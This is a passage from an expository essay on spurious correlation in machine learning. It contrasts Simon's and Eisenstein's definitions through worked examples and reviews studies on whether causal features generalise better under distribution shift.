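The rash does not appear in the equation for the disease, so inducing it changes nobody's diagnosis. The label is therefore counterfactually invariant to the rash, even though the rash predicts it, and the correlation is spurious by Eisenstein's definition. It is genuine by Simon's definition, because the disease causes the rash. Unlike the barometer reading, the rash responds to an intervention on the label. Curing everyone would reduce the share of people with a rash from 50% to 10%, whereas preventing a storm would not raise the barometer's needle.

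Simon's verdict fits ordinary usage better here, since nobody would advise the doctor to ignore the rash. A diagnosis that was invariant to the rash would be right only half the time. Eisenstein's condition is still the relevant one for a patient who wants to know whether treating the rash would cure the disease.

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call predicting a cause from its effect *anticausal* and consider it ubiquitous in machine learning. Their example is a program that reads handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the hand movements that produce the image. Redrawing the image as a 1 afterwards does not change the intended digit, which is the label. The label is therefore invariant to every pixel, and Eisenstein's definition, taken literally, would make every informative pixel spurious. It would not distinguish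 the strokes of the 7 from a coffee stain that happened to appear on most of the 7s.

### Does the opinion come before the review?

Eisenstein avoids this result by assuming that the text causes the labels, though he calls the question "vexed". For labels that cause the text, he suggests reversing the condition, so that a feature of the text is invariant if changing the label would not change it. "Delicious" is then not spurious for sentiment, because a disappointed customer would have chosen another word, but "the pizza" still is, because the customer would have eaten the same dish. He leaves the idea for future work.

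In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) decide whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input by looking at how people collected the data. If one item existed first and someone produced the other from it, the first is the cause. By this rule, the input causes the label in summarisation and parsing, while the label causes the input when a model infers an author's characteristics. Question answering can go either way, depending on the dataset. In SQuAD, annotators wrote questions about a passage that already contained the answers, but in Natural Questions, people had typed the questions into a search engine before anyone looked for answers. Jin and colleagues say the label causes the input in review sentiment classification, which is the opposite of Eisenstein's toy model.

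Both can be right, because "sentiment" can refer to two different labels. One is the customer's opinion, which helped produce the review and cannot change when someone edits the review later. The other is an annotator's judgement, which comes from reading the review and does change when someone replaces "delicious" with "disappointing". To apply Eisenstein's definition to a dataset, one therefore has to know whose sentiment the label records.

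Star ratings are harder to classify because, as Lyu and Jin (2023) point out in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, some customers choose a rating and then justify it, while others write down the pros and cons and then choose a rating. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to infer the order from finished reviews. They scored the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5. They inferred that the review came first if the star rating was closer to the average score of all the sentences, and that the rating came first if it was closer to the average score of the most extreme sentence and the last one. By this test, the review came first in 56% of the Yelp reviews, 54% of the Amazon reviews and 39% of the app reviews.

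These percentages are weak evidence about causal direction. The test relies on a finding about how people remember experiences, and it would divide any collection of reviews into two groups, even if every customer had chosen the stars first. Scoring errors can also change the result. One four-star review of a bar ends with a tip to ask for two dipping sauces "because one just won't do", which is probably a compliment, but the software scored the sentence 1.6. A neutral score of 3 would have put the review in the other group.

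Jin and colleagues instead measured whether the causal direction makes a difference to training. They expected it to because of a principle that Schölkopf and colleagues had also used, which is that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the process that produces its effect, while the distribution of an effect does carry information about how to infer the cause. Suppose a doctor knows that 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have the rash, and finds that 26% of the people in a town have it. The doctor can work out that 20% of the town is sick (18% sick with the rash, and 8% healthy with it), so a rash there means disease with a probability of 18/26, or about 0.69. The doctor has improved the prediction using data from people whose diagnosis is unknown. A count of sick people doesn't help someone predict the rash from the disease, because it doesn't show how often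 the disease causes a rash.

*Semi-supervised learning*, which trains a model on unlabelled inputs as well as labelled ones, should therefore help when the label causes the input and do little otherwise. In published results that Jin and colleagues collected, it raised scores by an average of 1.70 points in 50 tasks where the label causes the input and 0.04 points in 55 tasks where the input causes the label. By the same principle, adapting a model to texts from a new source should help more when the input causes the label, because the process that leads from text to label should stay the same when the texts change. The average gain from adaptation was 5.18 points in 22 tasks where the input causes the label and 1.26 points in 11 tasks where the label causes the input. Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.011 for semi-supervised learning and p = 0.023 for adaptation).

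They also used translations whose original language they knew. According to the principle, describing the originals and then the translations given the originals should take fewer bits than the reverse order. This held in five of six datasets. For English texts translated into Spanish, the totals were 2,080 kilobits starting with the originals and 2,427 starting with the translations. They attribute the exception, French translated into English, to the small dataset or to hidden common causes.

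The comparisons of published results are less controlled than the one with translations. Parsing differs from sentiment classification in many ways besides causal direction, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of published studies could have biased the averages. They had also classified the tasks by causal direction beforehand. The results support the claim that causal direction matters for training, but they don't confirm that the customers in any particular dataset formed their opinions before they wrote.

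### Two coins and a missing record

*Selection* can correlate two variables that have no common cause. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins many times and records only the tosses with at least one head. The records contain heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads in equal numbers, so each coin shows heads in two thirds of them. The second coin always shows heads when the first shows tails, but only half the time when the first shows heads. The covariance is 1/3 − (2/3)² = −1/9 and the variance of each coin is 2/9, so the correlation is −1/2.

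Neither coin affects the other, so the correlation is spurious by Simon's definition. It is spurious by Eisenstein's too, because turning over the first coin would leave the second as it was. (Turning over the head in heads-tails gives a pair that would not have entered the records, but the second coin still shows tails.)

The definitions agree here, but Simon's procedure of holding a third variable fixed fails. In this example, the third variable is whether the pair enters the records, and holding it fixed is what creates the correlation. Over all the tosses, the coins are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of 1/√3 with entering the records. The partial correlation is therefore

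(0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −1/2

Simon's formulas don't apply because they require the third variable to come first, and this one comes after both tosses. A variable that two others both affect is a *collider*. *Empirical methods that provide physical descriptions of dynamic cellular processes* explains that holding a collider fixed introduces a misleading link, whereas holding a common cause fixed removes one. Yule's investigator, who kept holding further attributes constant, could have created an illusory association while trying to remove one. Simon's advice to add variables until the system seems complete is safe only if the investigator takes their time order into account.

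An observer who sees only the records can't remove the correlation by adjusting for the selection, because every pair in the records was selected. Applied to the records alone, Suppes's definition wrongly classifies a tail on the first coin as a genuine cause of a head on the second, because the tail raises the probability of that head from 2/3 to 1 and no earlier event accounts for the increase.

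The same thing happens in medicine. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes Berkson's bias, in which a study of only hospital patients finds a negative correlation between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population. Similarly, if a website published only reviews that were detailed or positive, every short review on the site would be positive, and a model could learn to predict that short reviews are positive.

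### Effects that cancel

In Simon's linear system, a common cause can hide an effect, as it did with the coefficients a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and c = −0.3. These could describe fires, where z is the size of the fire, x the number of firefighters and y the damage, all standardised. Larger fires bring more firefighters (a) and do more damage (b), while firefighters reduce the damage (c). The correlation between firefighters and damage is zero, so there is no spurious correlation under either definition.

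If firefighters were slightly less effective, with c = −0.2, the correlation would be 0.1, so more firefighters would go with more damage even though they reduce it. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) calls an effect "inverse causation" when its sign is opposite to that of the correlation. Neither definition counts this correlation as spurious either, because both depend only on whether firefighters affect the damage, not on the direction of the effect. But a fire chief who sent fewer firefighters because of this correlation would make the damage worse, which would not happen if the correlation were spurious.

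Holding the size of the fire fixed uncovers the effect. With c = −0.3, the correlation between size and damage is b + ac = 0.32, and Simon's formula gives

c = (0 − 0.6 × 0.32) / (1 − 0.36) = −0.3

The result depends on the order of the variables, as it did for marriage and candy. The same three correlations also fit a system in which z is a collider:

- x = u_x
- y = u_y
- z = 0.6 x + 0.32 y + u_z

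Here x has no effect on y, and fixing z produces a negative correlation between them, like the one between the recorded coins. Someone who knows that the fire started before the firefighters arrived can reject this system, but the correlations alone are no reason to reject it.

Such cancellation is usually a coincidence, but some systems cancel influences by design. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) examines controllers, which work like thermostats. In one example, the controller's output depends directly only on the error, the gap between the desired value and the actual one. The output has a correlation of about 0.7 with the desired value and −0.7 with the outside disturbance, but about 0 with the error.

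The definitions themselves give different results when two effects of the same feature cancel. Suppose that an hour of exercise burns 400 calories and makes people hungry enough to eat 400 more, so their weight is the same as it would have been without the exercise. Suppose also that health-conscious people exercise more and drink less beer, so that exercise predicts a lower weight. The correlation is spurious by Eisenstein's definition, because nobody's weight would change with exercise, but not by Simon's, because exercise affects weight through the calories burnt and the calories eaten. If the model left out both kinds of calories, the coefficient of exercise in the equation for weight would be zero, and the correlation would be spurious by Simon's definition too. Simon accepted that causal order depends on the model, but by Eisenstein's definition the correlation is spurious in both models.

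Effects can also cancel across cases instead of within each one. Let z be a common cause of x and y, and let

y = z + w x

where w is a hidden variable, independent of x and z, that is 1 in half of all cases and −1 in the other half. For example, x might be the dose of a drug that helps half of the patients and harms the others equally. An observer who fits Simon's linear system treats w x as the error term. It is uncorrelated with x, since E(w x²) = E(w) E(x²) = 0, and uncorrelated with z for the same reason. Simon's two assumptions seem to hold, the formulas give c = 0, and the correlation between x and y comes out as spurious. But raising x by one unit changes y by one unit in every case, up or down, so Eisenstein's condition fails and the correlation is not spurious by his definition.

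*Causal Diagrams* agrees with Eisenstein on such cases. It draws an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second for at least one individual, even if the effects on different individuals cancel out. Simon's general idea of a causal relation is compatible with this convention. The mistake comes from his linear equations, which use the same coefficient for every individual.

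### Chance and shared trends

Some correlations arise by chance, with no third variable to explain them. Among 1,000 unrelated series of figures there are 499,500 pairs, and a test with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 5,000 of them as correlated. A wide search can therefore find pairs like divorce rates and margarine consumption, the comical example in *Association Is Not Causation*. Both definitions would call a chance correlation spurious if we applied them to the sample, but strictly they concern probabilities, and in the underlying distribution the feature does not predict the label. Searching for a common cause would be futile, and collecting new data would be enough to make the correlation fade.

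New data are less helpful if both series follow a trend. Yule (1926) called the resulting correlations "nonsense-correlations". He compared the proportion of English marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911 and found a correlation of 0.9512. The usual test would have counted this as significant because it treats each year as an independent observation.

Two invented series show how little it takes to produce this figure. Let each fall by one unit a year for 46 years, and add independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. The years themselves have a variance of (46² − 1)/12 = 176.25, so the correlation between the series is about

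176.25 / (176.25 + 9) = 0.951

The changes from one year to the next are uncorrelated, because the steady fall drops out and only the independent errors remain.

With the year as z, Simon's formula gives c = 0, as it would for a common cause. The year doesn't cause anything itself, but stands for whatever made each series fall, just as age stood for the changes that come with it in the marriage and candy example. The two declines may share causes or have separate ones, such as changing religious habits for the marriages and better sanitation for the deaths. If the causes are separate, the correlation is still spurious by both definitions, but no common cause explains it. Controlling for the year removes the correlation only because both declines took place over the same period.

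### The verdicts side by side

For the two series of Yule's, the table assumes that neither affected the other.

| Case | Example | Simon | Eisenstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Needle and storm | Spurious | Spurious |
| Label affects feature | Rash and disease | Genuine | Spurious |
| Selection | Recorded coins | Spurious | Spurious |
| Common cause hides an effect | Firefighters, c = −0.3 | No correlation | Not informative |
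| Common cause reverses the sign | Firefighters, c = −0.2 | Genuine | Not spurious |
| Effects cancel in every case | Exercise and weight | Genuine, if the model includes the calories | Spurious |
| Effects cancel across cases | Drug that helps half and harms half | Spurious, by the linear formulas | Not spurious |
| Shared trend | Marriages and deaths | Spurious | Spurious |
| Chance | Divorce and margarine | Spurious in the sample only | Spurious in the sample only |

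Small changes to the definitions would settle two of the three disagreements. The rash stops being spurious if Eisenstein's condition also requires that the feature would not change if the label did. The drug stops being spurious if Simon's "causal relation" includes an effect on even one individual. The disagreement over exercise and weight is harder to settle, because the two sides can agree on every equation and every counterfactual and still disagree about whether influences that never change the outcome are a causal relation.

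## Do non-causal correlations fail on new data?

People who call a correlation spurious often care less about causes than about whether a model that relies on it will fail on new data. Schwartz and Stanovsky keep these concerns separate. Eisenstein links them by arguing that non-causal features are inherently unlikely to be robust. If Eisenstein is wrong, knowing that changing a feature would not change the label is a poor guide to whether a model should use that feature.

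### One equation or three

The argument relies on *sparse mechanism shift*, a principle Eisenstein credits to a 2021 paper by Schölkopf and colleagues. Under this principle, complex causal systems usually consist of smaller independent parts, and a change of setting affects only a few of them. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) cites several other works that model differences between datasets this way.

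The barometer shows why this should favour causes. Its model has one equation each for the pressure, the needle and the storm. The probability of a storm given the pressure depends only on the third. The probability of a storm given the needle is

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | L) · P(L | X)

and the second factor depends on how common low pressure is and how reliably the needle follows it. All three equations therefore matter. The table changes one of them at a time.

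| Change from the original diary | P(storm given low pressure) | P(storm given fallen needle) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Pressure is low on 10% of days, not 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Needle is wrong on 30% of days, not 10% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Storms follow low pressure 60% of the time, not 80% | 0.60 | 0.56 |

In the second row, the barometer and the weather both work as before, but a fallen needle no longer means that a storm is more likely than not. If exactly one equation changes, and each is equally likely to change, the needle's relation to storms changes every time, while the pressure's changes one time in three. This makes the needle a less reliable predictor than the pressure, but it doesn't show that the needle will fail in any particular place, or by how much.

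Following the linguist Douglas Biber, Eisenstein adds that in language, frequencies are more likely than categorical facts about words to change from one kind of text to another. In the toy grammar, the taste for pizza or sushi should therefore change more readily than the meaning of "delicious", and when it does, the accuracy of a predictor that uses only the dish can fall from 80% to 20%. The correlation between "delicious" and praise is less secure than the word's meaning, because it also depends on how often reviewers use negation. The relation between the label and all its causes together should hold across these changes.

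A non-causal correlation is certain to fail if people start setting the feature themselves, without regard to the label, as with the taped needle.

### What Veitch and colleagues prove

Veitch and colleagues prove a guarantee for predictors that are counterfactually invariant to a feature Z. The guarantee covers new data that are *causally compatible* with the training data, meaning that the causal structure and label proportions are the same and only the common cause of Y and Z, or the rule for selecting cases, has changed. For example, books might be rare among the training reviews and common later.

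Under such a change, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors on the new data. The loss must be squared error or cross-entropy, and one of three conditions must hold:

- The label affects the text.
- The text affects the label, the association between Y and Z is purely spurious, and it comes from selection without a common cause.
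- The text affects the label, the association is purely spurious, it comes from a common cause without selection, and the effect of that cause on the label simply adds to the effect of the text.

The helpful reviews are the clearest example of why the effects must add. If book buyers give every review two extra votes, good writing adds as many votes to a book review as to a clothes review. But if only book buyers reward good writing, the average number of votes it adds depends on the share of books, and what it will be elsewhere can't be determined from the training data.

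This guarantee compares invariant predictors only with each other, so a predictor that uses Z could still do better on the new data. A second theorem shows that the invariant predictor does better than every other predictor in the worst case among all causally compatible datasets, if the association is purely spurious and no value of Z determines the label by itself. If the association is not purely spurious, another predictor can do better, because the invariant predictor has to ignore useful evidence such as the detail in enthusiastic reviews.

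Veitch and colleagues trained models on reviews in which sentiment and label agreed 30% of the time, then raised that share in the test data. When it reached 80%, the ordinary model for helpfulness votes did worse than chance. Models trained with the appropriate penalty held up better, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. Veitch and colleagues produced this shift themselves, by changing the association that their theorem allows to change. The experiment therefore supports the method where its assumptions hold, but does not show how often they hold.

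### Stable symptoms and unstable causes

A symptom can predict a disease equally well in two populations. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in populations with different skin tones. One symptom looks different on different skin, but the other may not. If it doesn't, a predictor that uses it along with the causes is as stable as one that uses only the causes, and probably more accurate. No amount of data from the first population can show whether that symptom will behave the same way in the second.

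Causal relations can also change. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which may have improved learning in Tennessee but helped much less in California. They add that social scientists see such variation as the rule, and that Cartwright argued that causal regularities often have a narrower scope than people assume.

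How far must a correlation weaken before it does harm? Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, ran a simulation that makes this easy to calculate. With a single non-causal feature r, their equation is

y = a x + s r + noise

where x is the causal feature and s is 1 in the training data. Let r and the noise each have a variance of 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent. A model trained on both features learns to add r. On new data, its mean squared error is (s − 1)² + 1, while a model that uses only x has an error of s² + 1.

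| s in the new data | Error using x only | Error using x and r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 2 | 1 |
| ½ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (r predicts nothing) | 1 | 2 |
| −1 (reversed) | 2 | 5 |

Using r is better as long as the correlation keeps more than half its original strength. Machlanski and colleagues tested the first and last rows and found the same ordering. But if their equation is read as a structural equation, r is a cause of y, and its effect changes sign. The simulation therefore shows that relying on an unstable feature is dangerous, whether or not the feature is a cause.

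*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) tested how relying less on spurious features affects accuracy. Its models learn which of two answers people prefer, partly from pairs marked as ties. Where spurious features predicted the winner, as in training, adding the full set of ties lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, from 86.0% to 84.2%. Where those features carried no information, it raised accuracy by 10.1 points, from 71.0% to 81.1%. Adding the ties would therefore raise overall accuracy if at least about 15% of future cases resembled the second setting. A developer would need a separate forecast of deployment to judge whether that many will, because the causal model doesn't provide one.

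### Sixteen tasks with real changes of setting

Nastl and Hardt made the most direct comparison of causal features with all features. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several groups or places. For each task, they trained models in one setting and tested them in that setting and in another. They classified a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affected the label and it was hard to argue that the label affected the feature. A wider "arguably causal" set also included doubtful cases and features that might both affect the label and be affected by it.

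One task was to predict whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes, with the settings divided by race. Of 25 features, four were causal: education, sex, marital status and past smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, since people with diabetes may change how they eat. High blood pressure and heart disease were effects of diabetes.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the old and new settings. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new setting than models that used only causal features. The causal models lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where they did so by predicting the more common outcome. In all five tasks that included effects of the label, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting.

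Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few mistakes in classifying the features could explain this. They dropped causal features one at a time, added others to the wider set, and tried 500 random sets of features per task. Almost none of these sets did better than using all the features. The exceptions came from a task about predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. Models for that task did better in new schools when the skill the question tested was left out of their inputs, even though that skill is about as clear a cause as any in the study.

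Some of the gap arises because the causal models had so few features. For deaths in hospital they used 5 of the 7,491 available, and in seven tasks they often did little more than predict the majority label. The wider set of features gives a fairer comparison. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the accuracy that models using this set lost on new data was indistinguishable from the loss with all features. So the remaining, non-causal features did not make the models noticeably more fragile, contrary to what one would expect from the argument from sparse mechanism shift.

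Nastl and Hardt don't think they have refuted the theory, because they doubt that ordinary tables of data meet its assumptions. The theory guarantees the smallest worst-case error if the data include every cause of the label, the way those causes produce the label stays the same, and the features may change by any amount.

Machlanski and colleagues reply that the study did not test the theory. They re-examined three tasks with especially large gaps and found that many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable relations to the label. Race and place of birth, for example, shifted a great deal in the income prediction task. Many non-causal features hardly shifted. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features or that there were unmeasured common causes.

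The second explanation is plausible, because the theory implies stability only for the distribution of the label given all its causes, and few datasets record them all. The first explanation does less to defend causal features. If researchers who consulted the medical and social literature can't identify the causes of diabetes or income well enough, an engineer is unlikely to do better. And if instability is itself a reason to deny that a feature is causal, no result could count against the claim that causal features are stable.

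### Cows on grass and cows on sand

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) give another reply in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most benchmarks with "accuracy on the line" lack the shifts that would expose the harm from spurious features. In these benchmarks, the models that are most accurate on data like their training data are also the most accurate on new data. If spurious features did much harm there, the models that exploited them best should have done worse on the new data.

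Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. Testing it on cows in a different meadow would not reveal that it relies on the grass, but testing it on cows in a desert would. *OoD-Bench* (2022) calls the first change *diversity shift*, where the new data contain new kinds of image, and the second *correlation shift*, where a feature's relation to the label changes. Many of the usual benchmarks contain mostly diversity shift. In one of them, according to *Spawrious* (2023), the test images come from later years than the training images but do not reverse the correlations learned in training.

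According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a suitable benchmark must have a shift that reverses the non-causal correlation or makes its signal much weaker relative to the noise. This fits the calculation above, in which the extra feature became harmful once its correlation had lost half its strength.

Averages can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models that were better overall did worse. Some groups made up more than half of the test set. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or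 central chest cavity. A search for examples that break a pattern will always find some, so the groups' size and coherence matter more than their existence, but a group that makes up half of the test set is hard to dismiss as a product of the search.

Methods designed to handle a reversed correlation don't always do well when one occurs. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added spurious correlations to medical data and then reversed them. Methods meant to generalise across settings did significantly better than ordinary training only when the added correlation was extreme, and even then they were far less accurate than a model trained without it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports more favourable results for a method based on assumptions about causal structure. The method was only competitive with others on average,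 but it was the most accurate in the worst setting, where the theory predicts an advantage.

This reply may be circular. If a benchmark counts as suitable only when the correlation reverses or weakens, a model that relies on the correlation will fail on it by design. Such a benchmark can show which models use the feature, but not how often the correlation will reverse in practice.

### Relearning what the colour means

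An engineer may be able to keep using an unstable feature by working out how it relates to the label in each new setting. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) describes a way to do this without any labels from the new setting. In its example, the task is to tell low coloured digits (label 0) from high ones (label 1). Because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every setting. Colour can predict it better, but which colour goes with which label varies between settings.

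The method first guesses the labels in the new setting from shape alone, then counts how the guesses vary with colour. Let e₀ and e₁ be the shares of correct guesses among examples labelled 0 and 1. Then

P(Y = 1 | red) = (P(guess = 1 | red) + e₀ − 1) / (e₀ + e₁ − 1)

Suppose both shares are 0.75 and 30% of the guesses for red digits are 1. The formula gives (0.3 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 0.1, so 90% of the red digits have the label 0. A model that had learned to associate red with 1 can now use red as evidence for 0 and combine it with the evidence from the shape.

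The correction works if shape keeps its relation to the label, predicts the label at least slightly, and is independent of colour among examples with the same label. In a simulation where the unstable feature reversed, ordinary training reached 9.9% accuracy, a method that relied on the stable feature reached 74.9%, and relearning the unstable feature raised accuracy to 89.2%. The gains on real images were smaller. For models trained on other kinds of picture and tested on sketches, accuracy rose from 65.4% with ordinary training to 71.8%. On a set of medical images, all the methods did about equally well.

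These results weaken the case for discarding a feature just because it is unstable. But they still depend on having a stable feature to start from, and identifying one takes the same knowledge about what will change.

A few labelled examples from the new setting can supply some of that knowledge. Kostin and colleagues study linear models with several candidate sets of features, when it isn't known which will be stable. With M candidates and n labelled examples, the best candidate's error must be lower than the others' by roughly log(M)/n before any method can reliably take advantage of the difference. Large shifts produce large differences in error, so causal knowledge helps most when the new setting is very different. After a small shift, the candidates perform too similarly to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one adds little error.

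### Which shifts would decide the question

The two sides mostly agree about what would happen under a given kind of shift.

| Change between settings | Better choice |
|---|---|
| The non-causal correlation keeps most of its strength | Use the feature |
| The correlation vanishes or reverses, and the causes work as before | Ignore it, or relearn it |
| The causes themselves begin to work differently | No general guarantee for either |

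To test fairly whether causal features are more reliable, researchers would need a shift in the data whose source they can identify without relying on the models' accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt suggest predicting hospital deaths before and after a change in the clinical information system. A new system could change how staff record a patient's condition without changing how the condition affects survival, so a model should fail if it relied on recording habits but not if it relied on the illness.

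Such a test could confirm the mechanism, but the practical dispute is also about how common these shifts are. To measure that, researchers would need a sample of real changes in setting that weren't selected for their effect on the correlation. Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks are closer to such a sample than benchmarks chosen because the correlation reverses, and in those tasks the non-causal features usually helped prediction.
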